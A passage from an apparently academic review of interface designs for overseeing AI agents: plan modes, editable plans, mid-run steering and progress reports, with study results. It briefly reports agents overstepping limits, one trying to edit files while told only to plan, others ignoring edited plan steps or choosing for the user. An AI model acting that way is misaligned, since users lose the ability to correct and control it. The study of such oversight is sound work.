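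Eight people then used ResQ for five days with their own formal emails. Three reported feeling less agency and control, and one of them said the role had changed "from that of an author to that of an editor". The other five noticed no such change, which they attributed to checking the content carefully, replacing words they would not normally use or having a personal stake in the email. Editing the draft may restore some of the control that answering questions takes away, although people who already feel responsible for an email may also be more likely to edit it.

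### Interfaces that the user and the agent build together

Questions and panels come before the work, but an interface can also adapt during it. In *DuetUI* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds an interface for the user's task and revises it in response to what the user does there. A user who wants to visit Barcelona first chooses a kind of trip, then gets a set of cards for booking flights, finding a room and planning the days. The user can drag the cards into a different order, set a budget with a slider and filter the results. The system records each action as a clue to what the user wants. If the user filters for bed and breakfasts, for instance, the agent looks for more of them and may rearrange the page to show larger photographs.

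In an experiment, 24 people did three everyday tasks with DuetUI and the same three with Stitch, a Google tool that generates interfaces from a conversation. They rated their sense of control at 3.86 out of 5 with DuetUI and 3.33 with Stitch, an effect size of 0.54. They spent 20 seconds per task on prompting with DuetUI and 49 with Stitch, but the whole task took about three minutes with either system. They spent the time saved on prompts on other interactions, and made 11.4 clicks or other inputs per task with DuetUI, compared with 2.6 with Stitch.

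This comparison is weak evidence of whether users' actions improved the result. Stitch produces designs for an interface, while DuetUI fills its interface with options and plans. One participant said DuetUI "basically gives me the plan directly". People may have felt more in control because the system did what they needed. Nobody scored the participants' final plans. In a separate test with simulated users, two experts rated DuetUI's output 4.11 out of 5 on average, and 3.80 when it ran without feedback from users' actions, but the difference was not significant. The flights and rooms were also simulated, so the agent could not make a costly booking by mistake.

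An agent that infers what users want from their clicks saves them typing, but this can make misunderstandings harder to spot. A user may open a filter out of curiosity, and the agent may treat this as a preference. Some participants felt compelled to follow the AI's reasoning or worried that it would take the design in a direction they did not want. One compared its eagerness to that of an "impatient customer service agent". When participants changed their minds, for example from flying to taking the train, some pressed a button to regenerate the interface rather than explain the change.

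### Who sets the agenda

These ratings of control may depend on who decides what can be adjusted and how soon the user sees the effect. Ease of use does not explain them, because DimSteer and ResQ both reduced effort, but users were split on how much control they felt with DimSteer and felt less control with ResQ.

| Interface | Who decides what the user can adjust | When the user sees the effect | Felt control |
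|---|---|---|---|
| DimSteer | The system, though users can add a slider | About 15 seconds after moving a slider | Evenly split between sliders and chat |
| Goal and structure panels | The system, though users can ask for changes | When the draft appears, after both panels | Lower than with chat |
| ResQ | The system, based on the incoming email | When the draft appears, after the questions | Lower than with prompting |
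| DuetUI | The system at first, then both | As the page updates after an action | Higher than with Stitch |

Choosing what to change appears to raise felt control. One person who preferred chat to DimSteer wrote, "It is up to me what I want to change." Seeing the effect promptly seems to help too. One DuetUI user valued being able to correct the AI's mistakes as they happened. Felt control was lower when the system chose a list of questions or fields and presented it before showing any result. The image-editing experiment described earlier, in which an AI built the controls, fits this pattern. However, none of these experiments varied one feature at a time. The panels, for example, also made the task longer and more demanding, which could by itself have lowered felt control.

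A system that chooses the questions can also limit users' actual control, because they may not think about anything it leaves out. In the meeting errand, an agent might ask whether the user prefers a morning or an afternoon and whether the message should sound formal or friendly. The user could answer both questions, and the agent could still write to forty people. Answering "The five attendees, or everyone on the team list?" would take one click and prevent the mistake. An agent with access to the calendar and the mailing list could notice the mismatch and ask.

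Designers should choose questions according to how much harm a wrong guess by the agent would do. Users should be able to skip a question, change an earlier answer, and use a text box beside the questions to add anything the system missed. Sliders and questions about a document can wait until there is a rough draft. But the agent has to ask who should receive an email before sending it, either in a form or during a plan mode like the one in some coding agents.

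## Reviewing and editing a plan before the agent starts

A plan lets the user correct an agent before it changes anything. In the meeting errand, this means replacing the "team" mailing list with the five attendees before any message goes out. For this to work, the plan has to show the mistake, the user has to notice it, and the agent has to follow the corrected version.

### How plan mode works

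In a typical plan mode, the agent reads whatever it needs, asks about anything unclear and writes a plan. The user changes or approves the plan before the agent starts work. *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the data company Snowflake's documentation for its coding agent, describes a version in which the agent can search files and ask questions but cannot modify anything or run destructive commands.

Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a similar arrangement in Claude Code. The agent explores the project and writes a plan. It cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan, except in a terminal session where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can ask for changes in a message or rewrite the plan in a text editor.

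Approving a plan also sets how closely the user will supervise the rest of the work. One option has the user review each edit, while another starts auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead. A user who chooses auto mode accepts the plan and also hands over most of the later decisions. Users can do this by accident, because the keys that switch modes elsewhere in Claude Code approve the plan when the approval prompt is open.

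Kumar and colleagues compared the plan modes of five products in June 2026: Claude Code, Cline, Cursor, VS Code and Shortcut AI, a spreadsheet agent. All five could ask clarifying questions and gave the agent read-only access while it planned. Only Cursor and VS Code kept the plan visible throughout. None let users rearrange or edit individual steps directly in the interface, or run only part of a plan. So changing a plan often means re-prompting the agent, but users can do this before a mistake has done any harm.

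An agent told to plan without acting may still act. When Kumar and colleagues gave a single agent instructions for both planning and acting, it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet during planning. They replaced it with two agents and gave the planning agent no editing tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports the opposite problem. An early version of its agent sometimes failed to leave plan mode and could not write anything until someone intervened. The later version also uses a separate agent for planning.

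### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether it helps to involve users in planning, execution or both. The 248 participants, recruited online, formed four groups of 60 to 64. One group could only edit the plan, one could only intervene during execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six tasks in a simulation, so a wrong payment lost no real money. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model even older than the GPT-4 Turbo used in the data analysis experiment.

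Each plan consisted of numbered main steps with more detailed sub-steps, and the agent turned each main step into exactly one action. Participants who could edit the plan could rewrite, add or delete steps, or split one into two. Those involved in the execution saw each action before the agent took it. They could let it proceed, comment on it, or choose a different action and fill in the details themselves. The researchers selected three tasks for which the agent's plan was sound and three for which it was flawed. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

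| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make two currency trades | Flawed: both trades in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Repay a credit card | Flawed: no step to find the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. Book a TV repair | Flawed: an extra step with no matching action | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Change some alarms | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
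| 5. Book two flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages did not differ significantly. ΔP, the measure of actual control introduced earlier, is here the change in success rate when users could edit the plan. It was −7 percentage points when the agent then worked alone and +3 points when the user stayed involved. Neither is evidence that editing gave people much control over the outcome.

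In task 1, the plan mentioned both trades and would have looked complete to most readers. But the agent took only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A few participants fixed this by splitting the step, which significantly raised the success rate from zero. To notice the problem, participants had to remember a rule from the tutorial about how the agent read plans.

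In task 4, the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday except Thursday, when it should ring at 8 in the evening. The agent's plan was correct, and without user involvement the agent succeeded 95% of the time. When people could edit the plan but not intervene afterwards, success fell to 75%. The edits seem to have caused the drop, because the same group's success rate was 94% when He and colleagues excluded the plans that had become worse.

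Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Deleting a step also removed its sub-steps, which held details the agent needed to act. Average plan quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. The real drop may have been slightly larger, since the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

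Reviewing the plan could not have revealed why Task 6 went wrong. In the plan, the agent was to show the user several itineraries and ask them to pick one. When it worked alone, the agent usually picked one itself, and its choice did not match the request. Participants who could intervene during execution could stop this, and they succeeded about four times as often, though still in fewer than a quarter of cases. Across all tasks, about a third of the plans with the highest quality rating still led to a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures the agent filled in a wrong detail, and in nearly half it could not produce a valid action.

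People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those involved in execution reported more effort. Involvement in either stage lowered people's confidence in that stage. One participant found the planning "really challenging" and mostly left the plans as they were because "they looked fine".

A current model would probably produce far fewer invalid actions than GPT-3.5-turbo, and many agents can now take several actions for one step, so the success rates are weak evidence of how today's products perform. The experiment is better evidence about people, who had trouble telling a good plan from a bad one and sometimes made the good ones worse.

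### Plausible but wrong plans

After the planning stage of each task, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. They then scored each answer for calibrated trust:

C = I(trusted, quality = 5) + I(not trusted, quality < 5)

I(…) is 1 when everything in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The quality rating runs from 1 to 5, and only a plan that covers every requirement and includes all necessary details gets a 5. C is therefore 1 if someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one, and 0 if they did the reverse.

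Average calibration was 0.51 in the group with no involvement and 0.50 in each of the others. Someone who trusted all six of the agent's original plans would have been right about the three sound ones and scored 0.50. Most participants came close to doing this. The published figures imply that, in the two groups that could not edit, an average of about 87% trusted the flawed plans, about the same share as trusted the sound ones. Being able to edit plans did not improve average calibration, and for the alarms it made calibration significantly worse.

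The formula is somewhat harsh on participants, because it scores their trust against the quality of the plan, although they were asked about the outcome. The credit card plan was rated only 3 out of 5, so trusting it counted as a mistake, yet the agent working alone repaid the card correctly 78% of the time. Trusting the plan for the trip to Japan counted as well calibrated, although the agent working alone almost always got the trip wrong. He and colleagues scored trust in the results of execution separately, and user involvement made no significant difference there either.

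They suggest people trusted the flawed plans because these were well organised and covered most of the request. A numbered list that repeats the user's words looks like evidence of understanding. Better models write more polished plans with fewer errors, which improves results but could make the remaining errors harder to find.

An interface can require people to think about a plan before they continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people who each reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a plausible error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to pick a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A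 third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth only clicked to proceed.

People who answered the assumption questions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked. It remains uncertain whether the questions help, because the paper's analyses conflict. The assumption group was the most accurate in the simpler comparison, but after adjusting for the tasks and participants' traits, it had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the group without questions (an odds ratio of 0.45, where 1 would mean no difference). Participants rated the two kinds of question together as the most helpful, but this combination did not significantly reduce overreliance, so their opinions are not a reliable guide.

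The questions did change what people looked at. In separate interviews with 12 people, five went to the draft first and paid less attention to the plan, but the questions made them go back to it, and often to the source material. One person returned to a step and realised that the AI had assumed it had information not in the source. Because the draft was already written, the experiment does not show how well the questions would work before an agent starts.

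### When the agent departs from the plan

Editing a plan helps only if the agent follows the edited version, and often nothing forces it to, because the plan is just text in the model's instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix reported bugs, across four models. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the bug, fix the code and check the fix.

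Some models often skipped the test phase. When the researchers deleted it from the plan, two models still wrote a test in many runs. When the researchers moved it after the fix, one model still wrote the test first. Liu and colleagues attribute this to habits the models learned in training. Deleting or reordering a step may therefore have little effect, just as GPT-4 Turbo sometimes appeared to ignore edited assumptions.

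To measure how closely an agent followed its plan, they used the formula

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity is lower when the agent adds phases that were not in the plan. Suppose the plan for the meeting errand has four steps and the agent skips the one that confirms the recipients. Coverage and order are both 3/4 and fidelity is 1, so compliance is about 0.83. This score seems high even though the agent skipped the step that would have prevented the mistake. A designer who uses such a score should separately check that the agent carried out the steps the user added or changed.

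All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. But a plan with a phase missing could be worse than no plan, and adding a sensible phase, such as running the existing tests at the start, sometimes lowered success too. This makes the damage in the alarm task less surprising, since users who delete a step may remove something the agent relies on. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models, which suggests that an interface should remind the agent of the approved plan as it works. The standard plan was the coding agent's default, and the researchers wrote the variations. Each version was the same for every bug, so the study does not show how agents respond when a user edits the plan for a particular task.

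### A plan mode for spreadsheets

Kumar and colleagues built a plan mode for an agent that works in Microsoft Excel. In their example, a user asks for a household budget. The user answers the agent's questions about the period and the sources of income but skips one about charts. The agent doesn't repeat unanswered questions. If it needs the information, it makes an assumption and states it in the plan. The plan has at most seven one-sentence steps and no technical details. The user deletes an irrelevant category for debt payments, asks in the chat for a spending chart, and runs the first four steps to see whether the budget is going in the right direction before running the rest.

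In the study, 24 people who regularly used spreadsheets did one task with Plan Mode and a similar one with Act Mode, in which the same agent started work immediately. Half created a budget and a schedule, and the other half used tables of data to choose a holiday and a film. Both modes ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers recorded from the conversations when users stated each requirement, including additions and changes to earlier ones. The table gives the average number per task.

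| When users stated a requirement | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| On their own initiative | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| In answer to a question from the agent | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| After reading the plan | 0.7 | – |
| After seeing changes to the workbook | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and stated almost six times as many requirements in their answers as they did after reading a plan. The questions also drew out more detail on things they had already mentioned. But the number of new requirements was nearly the same in both modes, at 6.5 and 6.4. With Plan Mode, people mostly said the same things earlier, before the agent had built anything. Asking questions without showing a plan might have achieved much of this, but the study did not test that.

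Users stated more at the start with Plan Mode, so they had less to correct later. They refined the workbook over 1.4 turns, compared with 2.2 with Act Mode. The model also generated fewer tokens (short pieces of text), about 11,000 compared with 17,000, possibly in part because the workbooks were smaller. The typical budget had 4.5 tables with Plan Mode and 10.5 with Act Mode, although the larger budgets did not cover much more. The whole task still took longer with Plan Mode, 10.4 minutes compared with 8.8, because answering questions and reading the plan took more time than the refinements users avoided.

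The finished workbooks had similar contents, and 22 of the 24 people were "very satisfied" with them after using Plan Mode, compared with 23 after using Act Mode. The researchers counted features such as charts and expense categories but did not grade the workbooks' quality, so they would not have detected whether Plan Mode made them more or less accurate. Because nearly everyone was very satisfied with both, the ratings could hardly show whether one mode was better.

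Participants nevertheless preferred Plan Mode on most questions about creativity and collaboration, including how well they could steer the agent towards their goals. The preference was stronger for creating a workbook than for analysing data, and stronger for longer tasks. The nine people who stated the most requirements in their opening requests enjoyed Act Mode more, and seven people said it made gradual refinement easier or quicker. One thought that if they had to plan that much, they "might as well just do that" themselves. The tutorial may have influenced these opinions, since it demonstrated Plan Mode's special features but introduced Act Mode only briefly.

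### Controls that people like but do not use

Participants in the spreadsheet study rarely used the features that set Plan Mode apart. Only two edited a step in the interface, and only ten changed the agent's first plan in any way, including by sending a message. Six ran part of a plan. Yet 14 spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the steps, often describing this as a way to control the agent.

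Kumar and colleagues argue that such controls are valuable even when nobody uses them, because seeing the agent's steps and being able to change them improves the collaboration. They point to the data analysis experiment described earlier, in which editable steps also made people feel more in control without clearly improving results. The argument has some merit. People rarely use a car's emergency brake, but they have good reason to want one. If a budget plan is fine, users are right to leave it alone, and knowing they can still change it may make them more willing to give the agent a large task. A visible plan can also help them work out what they want.

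The objection is that a control protects only those who notice when they need it. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones. An edit button reassures someone who can't tell the two apart without protecting them, and the reassurance might lead them to check the finished work less carefully. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. Their users answered most of the agent's questions and then usually accepted its plan, so the agent may have largely determined which parts of the task got attention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also partly supports the objection. An interface that displayed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions raised people's confidence but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

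The disagreement is about whether people would use the control if a plan were wrong. The spreadsheet study cannot settle this, because the researchers did not plant errors in the plans and the tasks had no single right answer. Until a test with flawed plans shows that users catch the errors, a designer can claim only that an unused edit button makes the product more pleasant. That may be reason enough to include one in a budgeting tool, but it is a poor reason to let an agent make payments without any other safeguard.

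### Choosing what goes into a plan and when to show it

None of these experiments compared long plans with short ones. The spreadsheet prototype's limit of seven sentences is a reasonable starting point, especially since some participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* complained that the more detailed plans were too long. But a short plan can leave out details that users need to spot a mistake. For example, "Notify team" doesn't show that the message will go to forty people.

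The plan should therefore be specific about any detail where a mistake would be serious, such as who will receive a message, how much money will move and which files will change. Routine details can stay hidden until the user asks for them. He and colleagues suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step, so that users can see the effect of their edits. In the currency task, this would have shown one trade where the user had asked for two. For software projects, *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plans most often cover the steps, the files involved and how to test the result. It recommends including all three by default but does not settle whether written plans improve the work. The plan for the meeting errand could include a similar test. After moving the event, the agent would check that the new time falls within working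 hours for all five attendees.

The agent should ask questions before it writes the plan, since people readily answer questions but seldom correct a plan. It should not ask about anything it can settle by looking at the files, and it should list its remaining assumptions in the plan, where the user can at least see them. A plan may not be needed when a task is simple and easy to reverse, such as setting an alarm, or when the opening request already contains the necessary details. Most products leave it to the user to turn plan mode on, but inexperienced users may not know which tasks would benefit, so the agent could suggest it for long or consequential ones. Whether a review is worth the time depends on how often it prevents errors and how serious those errors would be.

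Partial execution is most useful when an unfinished result makes sense by itself. A user can tell from a budget with income and expenses but no charts whether the agent has understood, whereas half of a change to a program may not even run. Partial execution also helps with mistakes that appear only once the agent starts work, like the choice of itinerary in the Japan task. The best place to pause is just before an action the user cannot undo. In the meeting errand, the agent could find a slot and draft the message, then stop and show the user the time and the full list of recipients before sending anything. If something unexpected happens, such as an attendee declining the new time, the agent should be able to revise the plan and show the user what has changed.

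## Watching and redirecting the agent while it works

Some mistakes cannot show up in a plan because they depend on what the agent finds after it starts. Suppose the agent is following an approved plan for the meeting errand and sees in the calendars that one of the five attendees is away all next week. It can book a time without her, try the week after, or stop and ask. The user can still make that decision before any email goes out if they can follow what the agent is doing and have a control that changes what it does next.

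### Ways to step in

The most direct way to control a working agent is to interrupt it. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for running several agents at once, with two ways to redirect them. Typing a message while an agent is working interrupts its current turn and redirects it, which is useful if the agent is about to email the wrong people. Users can also edit the written description of the task, which the agent rereads after its turn ends, so this suits a new preference that can wait.

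Users can also take over from the agent. Magentic-UI, a research system for tasks such as web browsing, combines this with shared planning, an approach Zhao and colleagues sum up as co-planning and co-tasking. In co-planning, the user can add, edit or remove steps in the agent's plan. In co-tasking, the user and agent share the work, and the user can interrupt the agent or take control during the run. For the meeting errand, a user might delete the step that emails the "team" list and let the agent start. If it then opens the wrong person's calendar, the user can stop it, open the right one themselves and let the agent carry on.

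Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cocoa* that interrupting the agent and taking over from it are reactive, so they work only if the user keeps track of where the agent has gone wrong. Cocoa, their document editor for researchers, has a built-in agent and lets users arrange some of the handovers in advance. Each step of the plan belongs to either the agent or the user, and the user can reassign it with a switch. When the agent reaches one of the user's steps, it stops, highlights the step and waits. Between those steps, the user can let the agent continue or have it pause after the current step.

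Cocoa users can also change what a step produced. If the agent has searched for papers, the user can remove irrelevant ones and add others before the agent summarises the list. After seeing the results, the user can rewrite a later step, or go back to an earlier one and run it again.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for developers working with teams of agents that send each other messages. Its main feature is letting a developer return to any earlier message, rewrite it and run the team again from there. To allow this, AGDebugger saves the agents' state before each message. Going back restores that state, but it cannot undo actions the agents have taken outside the system, such as sending an email.

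The last system, AMBIPOM, from *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), shows the plan as a diagram of connected steps. It offers two kinds of advanced edit. Users can select part of the plan and describe a change to that part alone, or they can merge and split steps, optionally with an AI model doing the rewriting. They can also run a single step, look at its output and revise the plan before running the rest.

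### Better steering without clearly better results

The table covers experiments on four of these systems and on MUSE, the data science interface described earlier. MUSE lets users question or revise a step while the agent is running.

| System | Participants | Compared with | What participants reported | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGDebugger | 14 | Nothing | No ratings to compare | No comparison |
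| Cocoa | 16 | A chat with the same agent | Easier to steer, but not significantly easier to use or more useful | Nobody graded them |
| AMBIPOM | 13 | The same interface with simpler edits | Less mental effort | 33 of 52 answers correct, against 37 of 52 |
| MUSE | 15 | Raw logs, or summaries with warnings | More confidence, trust and control | 9 of 10 tasks succeeded, against 5 and 9 |
| AgentGUI | 8 | The agent's standard dashboard | Less mental demand, effort and frustration | 93% of questions about finished runs correct, against 80%; nobody steered an agent |

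In the Cocoa experiment, 16 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers each brought two open questions from their own projects. They spent about 25 minutes working on one with Cocoa and about 25 minutes on the other with the chat. They rated the statement "I could easily steer the system towards doing something helpful" on a five-point scale. The median was 3 for the chat and 4 for Cocoa (p = .005), and nobody rated Cocoa lower. The median for ease of use was 4.5 for the chat and 4 for Cocoa, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median for a combined rating of usefulness and insightfulness was 3.5 for both.

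Participants used Cocoa's controls, unlike the spreadsheet users, who praised editable plans but didn't edit them. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. With the chat, they spent 54% of the session reading the agent's output and 3% trying to change it. With Cocoa, they spent 34% reading and 15% refining the output or doing steps of their own. Part of the reason may be that an intermediate result gives people something specific to object to. One participant saw the papers the agent had found and reran the search for the venues they preferred. The participants were also experts in the subject, so they could recognise a poor list of papers.

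Cocoa's users therefore had more opportunities to steer, used them, and noticed the difference. We don't know whether they produced better research, because their ratings of usefulness did not rise and no one else assessed the output. The chat also had no editable plan, so the gain in steerability may come as much from having a plan as from being able to change it halfway.

The AMBIPOM experiment did grade the answers. Thirteen people from an industrial research lab received plans that could contain errors and had to repair them to answer questions correctly, such as the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball award winners. Each person did four questions with the advanced edits and four without. In total, they got four fewer answers right with the advanced edits, but this is weak evidence from only 13 people, and the difference was not tested for significance. The average task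 took just over eight minutes with or without the advanced edits.

Editing the plan directly took less mental effort when merging and splitting were available (3.9 compared with 4.4 on a seven-point scale), but participants performed more operations, about 45 rather than 30. He, Kim and colleagues conclude that the richer tools shifted effort from making changes to checking that the changed plan still fitted together.

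A separate test without users suggests why a narrower edit may not be safer. The researchers damaged working plans in known ways and had an AI model repair them from written instructions. They also ran the repaired plans for arithmetic problems. When the model rewrote the entire plan, 84% of these plans gave the right answer. When it saw and rewrote only the selected part, 55% did, and showing it the rest of the plan raised this only to 66%. Selecting one part worked well for rewording a step, but when a step was missing, success was 13%, compared with 86% for rewriting everything. Unlike the others, the instructions for rewriting the whole plan named the steps by number, which may have helped.

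Participants expected the opposite. One described asking for changes to the whole plan as "rolling a dice", and worried that the model might ruin the parts that were already right. In the test, rewriting the whole plan left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average for every type of repair. Limiting a change to one part of the plan gives users a reasonable sense of control over its side effects, but it can hide information the model needs to make the change properly. An interface can reduce this conflict by letting the model read the whole plan and showing the user which steps the model proposes to change.

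MUSE produced the largest differences in how people felt. Its users rated their confidence in the results at 5.8 on average, compared with 4.2 and 2.6 in the other two groups, and gave significantly higher ratings for trust and control. They took 17 minutes per task, compared with 26 for the group with raw logs (p = .035). The group with summaries and warnings had the same success rate as MUSE users and took about 19 minutes, which was not significantly longer, so the higher ratings for trust and control did not come with clearly better results.

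Chen and colleagues also recorded which warnings people acted on. Participants asked for seven revisions after warnings about method, such as testing a prediction model on only one split of the data. Warnings about what the data meant were much more common but led to only two revisions and one question. A button that offers a repair is enough when the repair is standard, but deciding whether a blank field means "none" or "unknown" requires knowledge of the data that the button doesn't supply.

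The AgentGUI experiment tested how well people could read an agent's run, not how well they could steer it. Eight people answered questions about finished runs, such as how long the agent had spent on something or which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, or 38% less time (p = .023). Accuracy was also higher with AgentGUI, partly because of one score of 50% with the dashboard. Reading a run faster may help people catch mistakes sooner, but finding a requested fact is easier than noticing an unexpected one during a live run.

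Zhao and colleagues also had an AI model steer the agent. After the agent stopped, this "manager" compared the agent's files with the task and told it what was missing. In 50 runs with a small model, the completion rate rose from 44% to 78% after one such audit. However, they measured completion only by whether the required files existed, and they did not test whether simply asking the agent to try again would have achieved some of the same gain.

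The AGDebugger study instead examined how people steer agents. Its participants repaired runs in which a team of five agents had answered a question wrongly, in one case after exchanging 71 messages about a baseball statistic. Participants mostly made instructions more specific, simplified what an agent had to do, or changed the plan. One remaining problem, according to Epperson and colleagues, is that users find it hard to tell whether an edit had any effect. An agent's answer can vary from run to run, so a better answer after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it. Rerunning the original message unedited would give the user a comparison.

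### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Every interface control in the previous sections depends on someone being there to use it. Agents often work for a minute or several minutes at a time, and Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about what they do while they wait. One said that the agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". People could watch if they knew the wait would last ten seconds, or leave if they knew it would last an hour, but when they don't know, both choices have drawbacks.

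Ten of the 12 often stayed to watch for errors. This sometimes helped, as when one person saw the agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. More often they felt they were wasting time, because the trace was too dense to follow. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Users who switch away still have to supervise the agent, since it may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. They then have two things to monitor, and when they return to the agent, they have lost track of what it was doing.

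An estimate of the remaining time would help, but it is hard to provide. Pu and colleagues tried having an AI model predict how long each wait would last, but dropped the idea because the predictions were inaccurate and usually too long. They instead built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one. It reads the agent's run, lists decisions the agent made without instruction, suggests directions to explore and answers questions. It cannot change the agent's work, but the user can draft a message there and send it to the agent later.

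Sixteen people made short promotional videos or simple web applications, once with Sidecar and once without. Half of all waits lasted less than about 75 seconds. Participants spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. With Sidecar, they also reported less fragmented attention and felt more involved in what the AI was doing. Six noticed a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working. One of them, who was building a game, could see what kind of game it was becoming and step in, but without Sidecar didn't understand this until the finished screen appeared.

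This attention took effort, with a median mental demand rating of 5 out of 7 with Sidecar and 2.5 without. Participants welcomed the effort of thinking about the task, but they also had to work out how suggestions related to the agent's current work. One person followed up a suggestion, found another waiting, and described a loop of thinking ahead. A designer who could not code had no use for decisions about an algorithm and wanted to know where the spacing and fonts came from. Nobody assessed the finished videos and applications, so the experiment shows that people supervised more closely, but not whether the work improved.

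The list of decisions is probably the most promising part for a designer, because it shows what a user might want to change and omits the rest of the trace. In the meeting errand, it could read "Chose the 'team' list (40 people)". Participants preferred such notes to stay in the background, where they could ignore them. A background note is fine for a choice of font, but a user who is answering other email will miss one about forty recipients. If the next action is serious, the agent should wait for permission.

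### Progress reports and trust

A simpler way to handle waiting is for the agent to say what it is doing. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a voice assistant in a mock-up of a car. In one task, the driver asked for a route to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, with a charging stop if the battery would fall below 10%. One version confirmed that it was planning, then stayed silent until it had the full answer. The other announced its steps and findings about every five seconds, for instance that it had found Lukas Bergheim in the contacts.

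All 45 participants used both versions, sometimes while also keeping a simulated car in its lane. The researchers scripted every response, so both versions did the same work in the same time, either 26 or 45 seconds. Participants still felt that the version with progress reports was much faster (effect size 1.01). They also trusted it more (effect size 0.38) and found the task slightly less demanding with it.

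The work was identical, so better work cannot explain the rise in trust. The extra trust may still be reasonable, because a driver who hears the contact's name has more evidence that the assistant understood than one who hears nothing for half a minute. But the assistant never reported a wrong contact in the experiment, so the results cannot show whether drivers would have noticed the error or whether the steady updates would have reassured them anyway.

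In interviews, participants wanted detailed reports at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable. They wanted the detail back for new, ambiguous or important requests. In the AMBIPOM study, however, participants came to trust the AI-assisted edits but checked intermediate results less in the second half of the session, apparently because they were tired. An interface that shortens its reports as trust grows would therefore remove information when users are already checking less. As with plans, it would be safer to keep showing serious details, such as the recipients of an email, even after many successful tasks.

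### The cost of stopping and going back

Interrupting an agent can waste work that was going well. One Sidecar participant had ideas to pass on while the agent was running but held them back, saying "I can't yet because then I interrupt it". A message queue solves this for ideas that can wait. The interface should show whether a message will stop the agent now or reach it after the current turn, as AgentGUI does with its two kinds of change. Otherwise users have to guess, and a wrong guess either loses work or lets a mistake go ahead.

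Going back to an earlier step is more disruptive because later steps often depend on it. When a Cocoa user reruns a step, the agent also reruns everything after it. If an edit makes the rest of the plan incoherent, Cocoa removes the later steps and writes new ones, which happened 14 times in the experiment. This keeps the plan consistent, but participants sometimes wanted to keep the old steps because the results were still useful. A similar problem in the data analysis interfaces described earlier discouraged people from editing at all.

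Some of Cocoa's users checked each result before the agent moved on. One pointed out that correcting the first step after a full run would mean rerunning all the later ones. Others let the agent run ahead while they read, reasoning that this would save time if nothing needed changing.

Which of them is right depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. In a hypothetical plan with six two-minute steps, if the agent makes a mistake in step 2 and the user notices only at the end, repeating steps 2 to 6 takes ten minutes. If the user notices immediately, the agent repeats only step 2, which saves eight minutes. Pausing for half a minute after each of the first five steps adds 2.5 minutes to every run. If the user always catches the mistake, these pauses save time overall only when it occurs in more than 2.5/8, or about 31%, of runs. A single pause after step 2 saves time when the mistake occurs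 in more than 0.5/8, or about 6%, of runs.

A few well-placed pauses are therefore better than a pause after every step, at least when only time is at stake. Besides before an irreversible action, the best place to pause is after a step that much of the later work depends on, such as choosing which papers to summarise. The agent can continue through the other steps while the user reads.

The interface can also make going back easier, for example by marking only the steps that an edit affects, as a participant in the data analysis experiment suggested. Feng, Pu and colleagues suggest letting a plan branch, so that the old steps and their results remain beside the new ones. One participant in their week-long trial did something similar by hand, keeping a list of papers they knew to be relevant and improving only the step that followed. In the meeting errand, a user who changes the wording of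 the message should not have to watch the agent search five calendars again and perhaps find a different day.

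## Approving individual actions

In the meeting errand, an approval prompt just before the agent sends the email gives the user a last chance to stop it. The usefulness of that chance depends on what the prompt shows and how many other prompts the user has already clicked through.

### What the prompt shows

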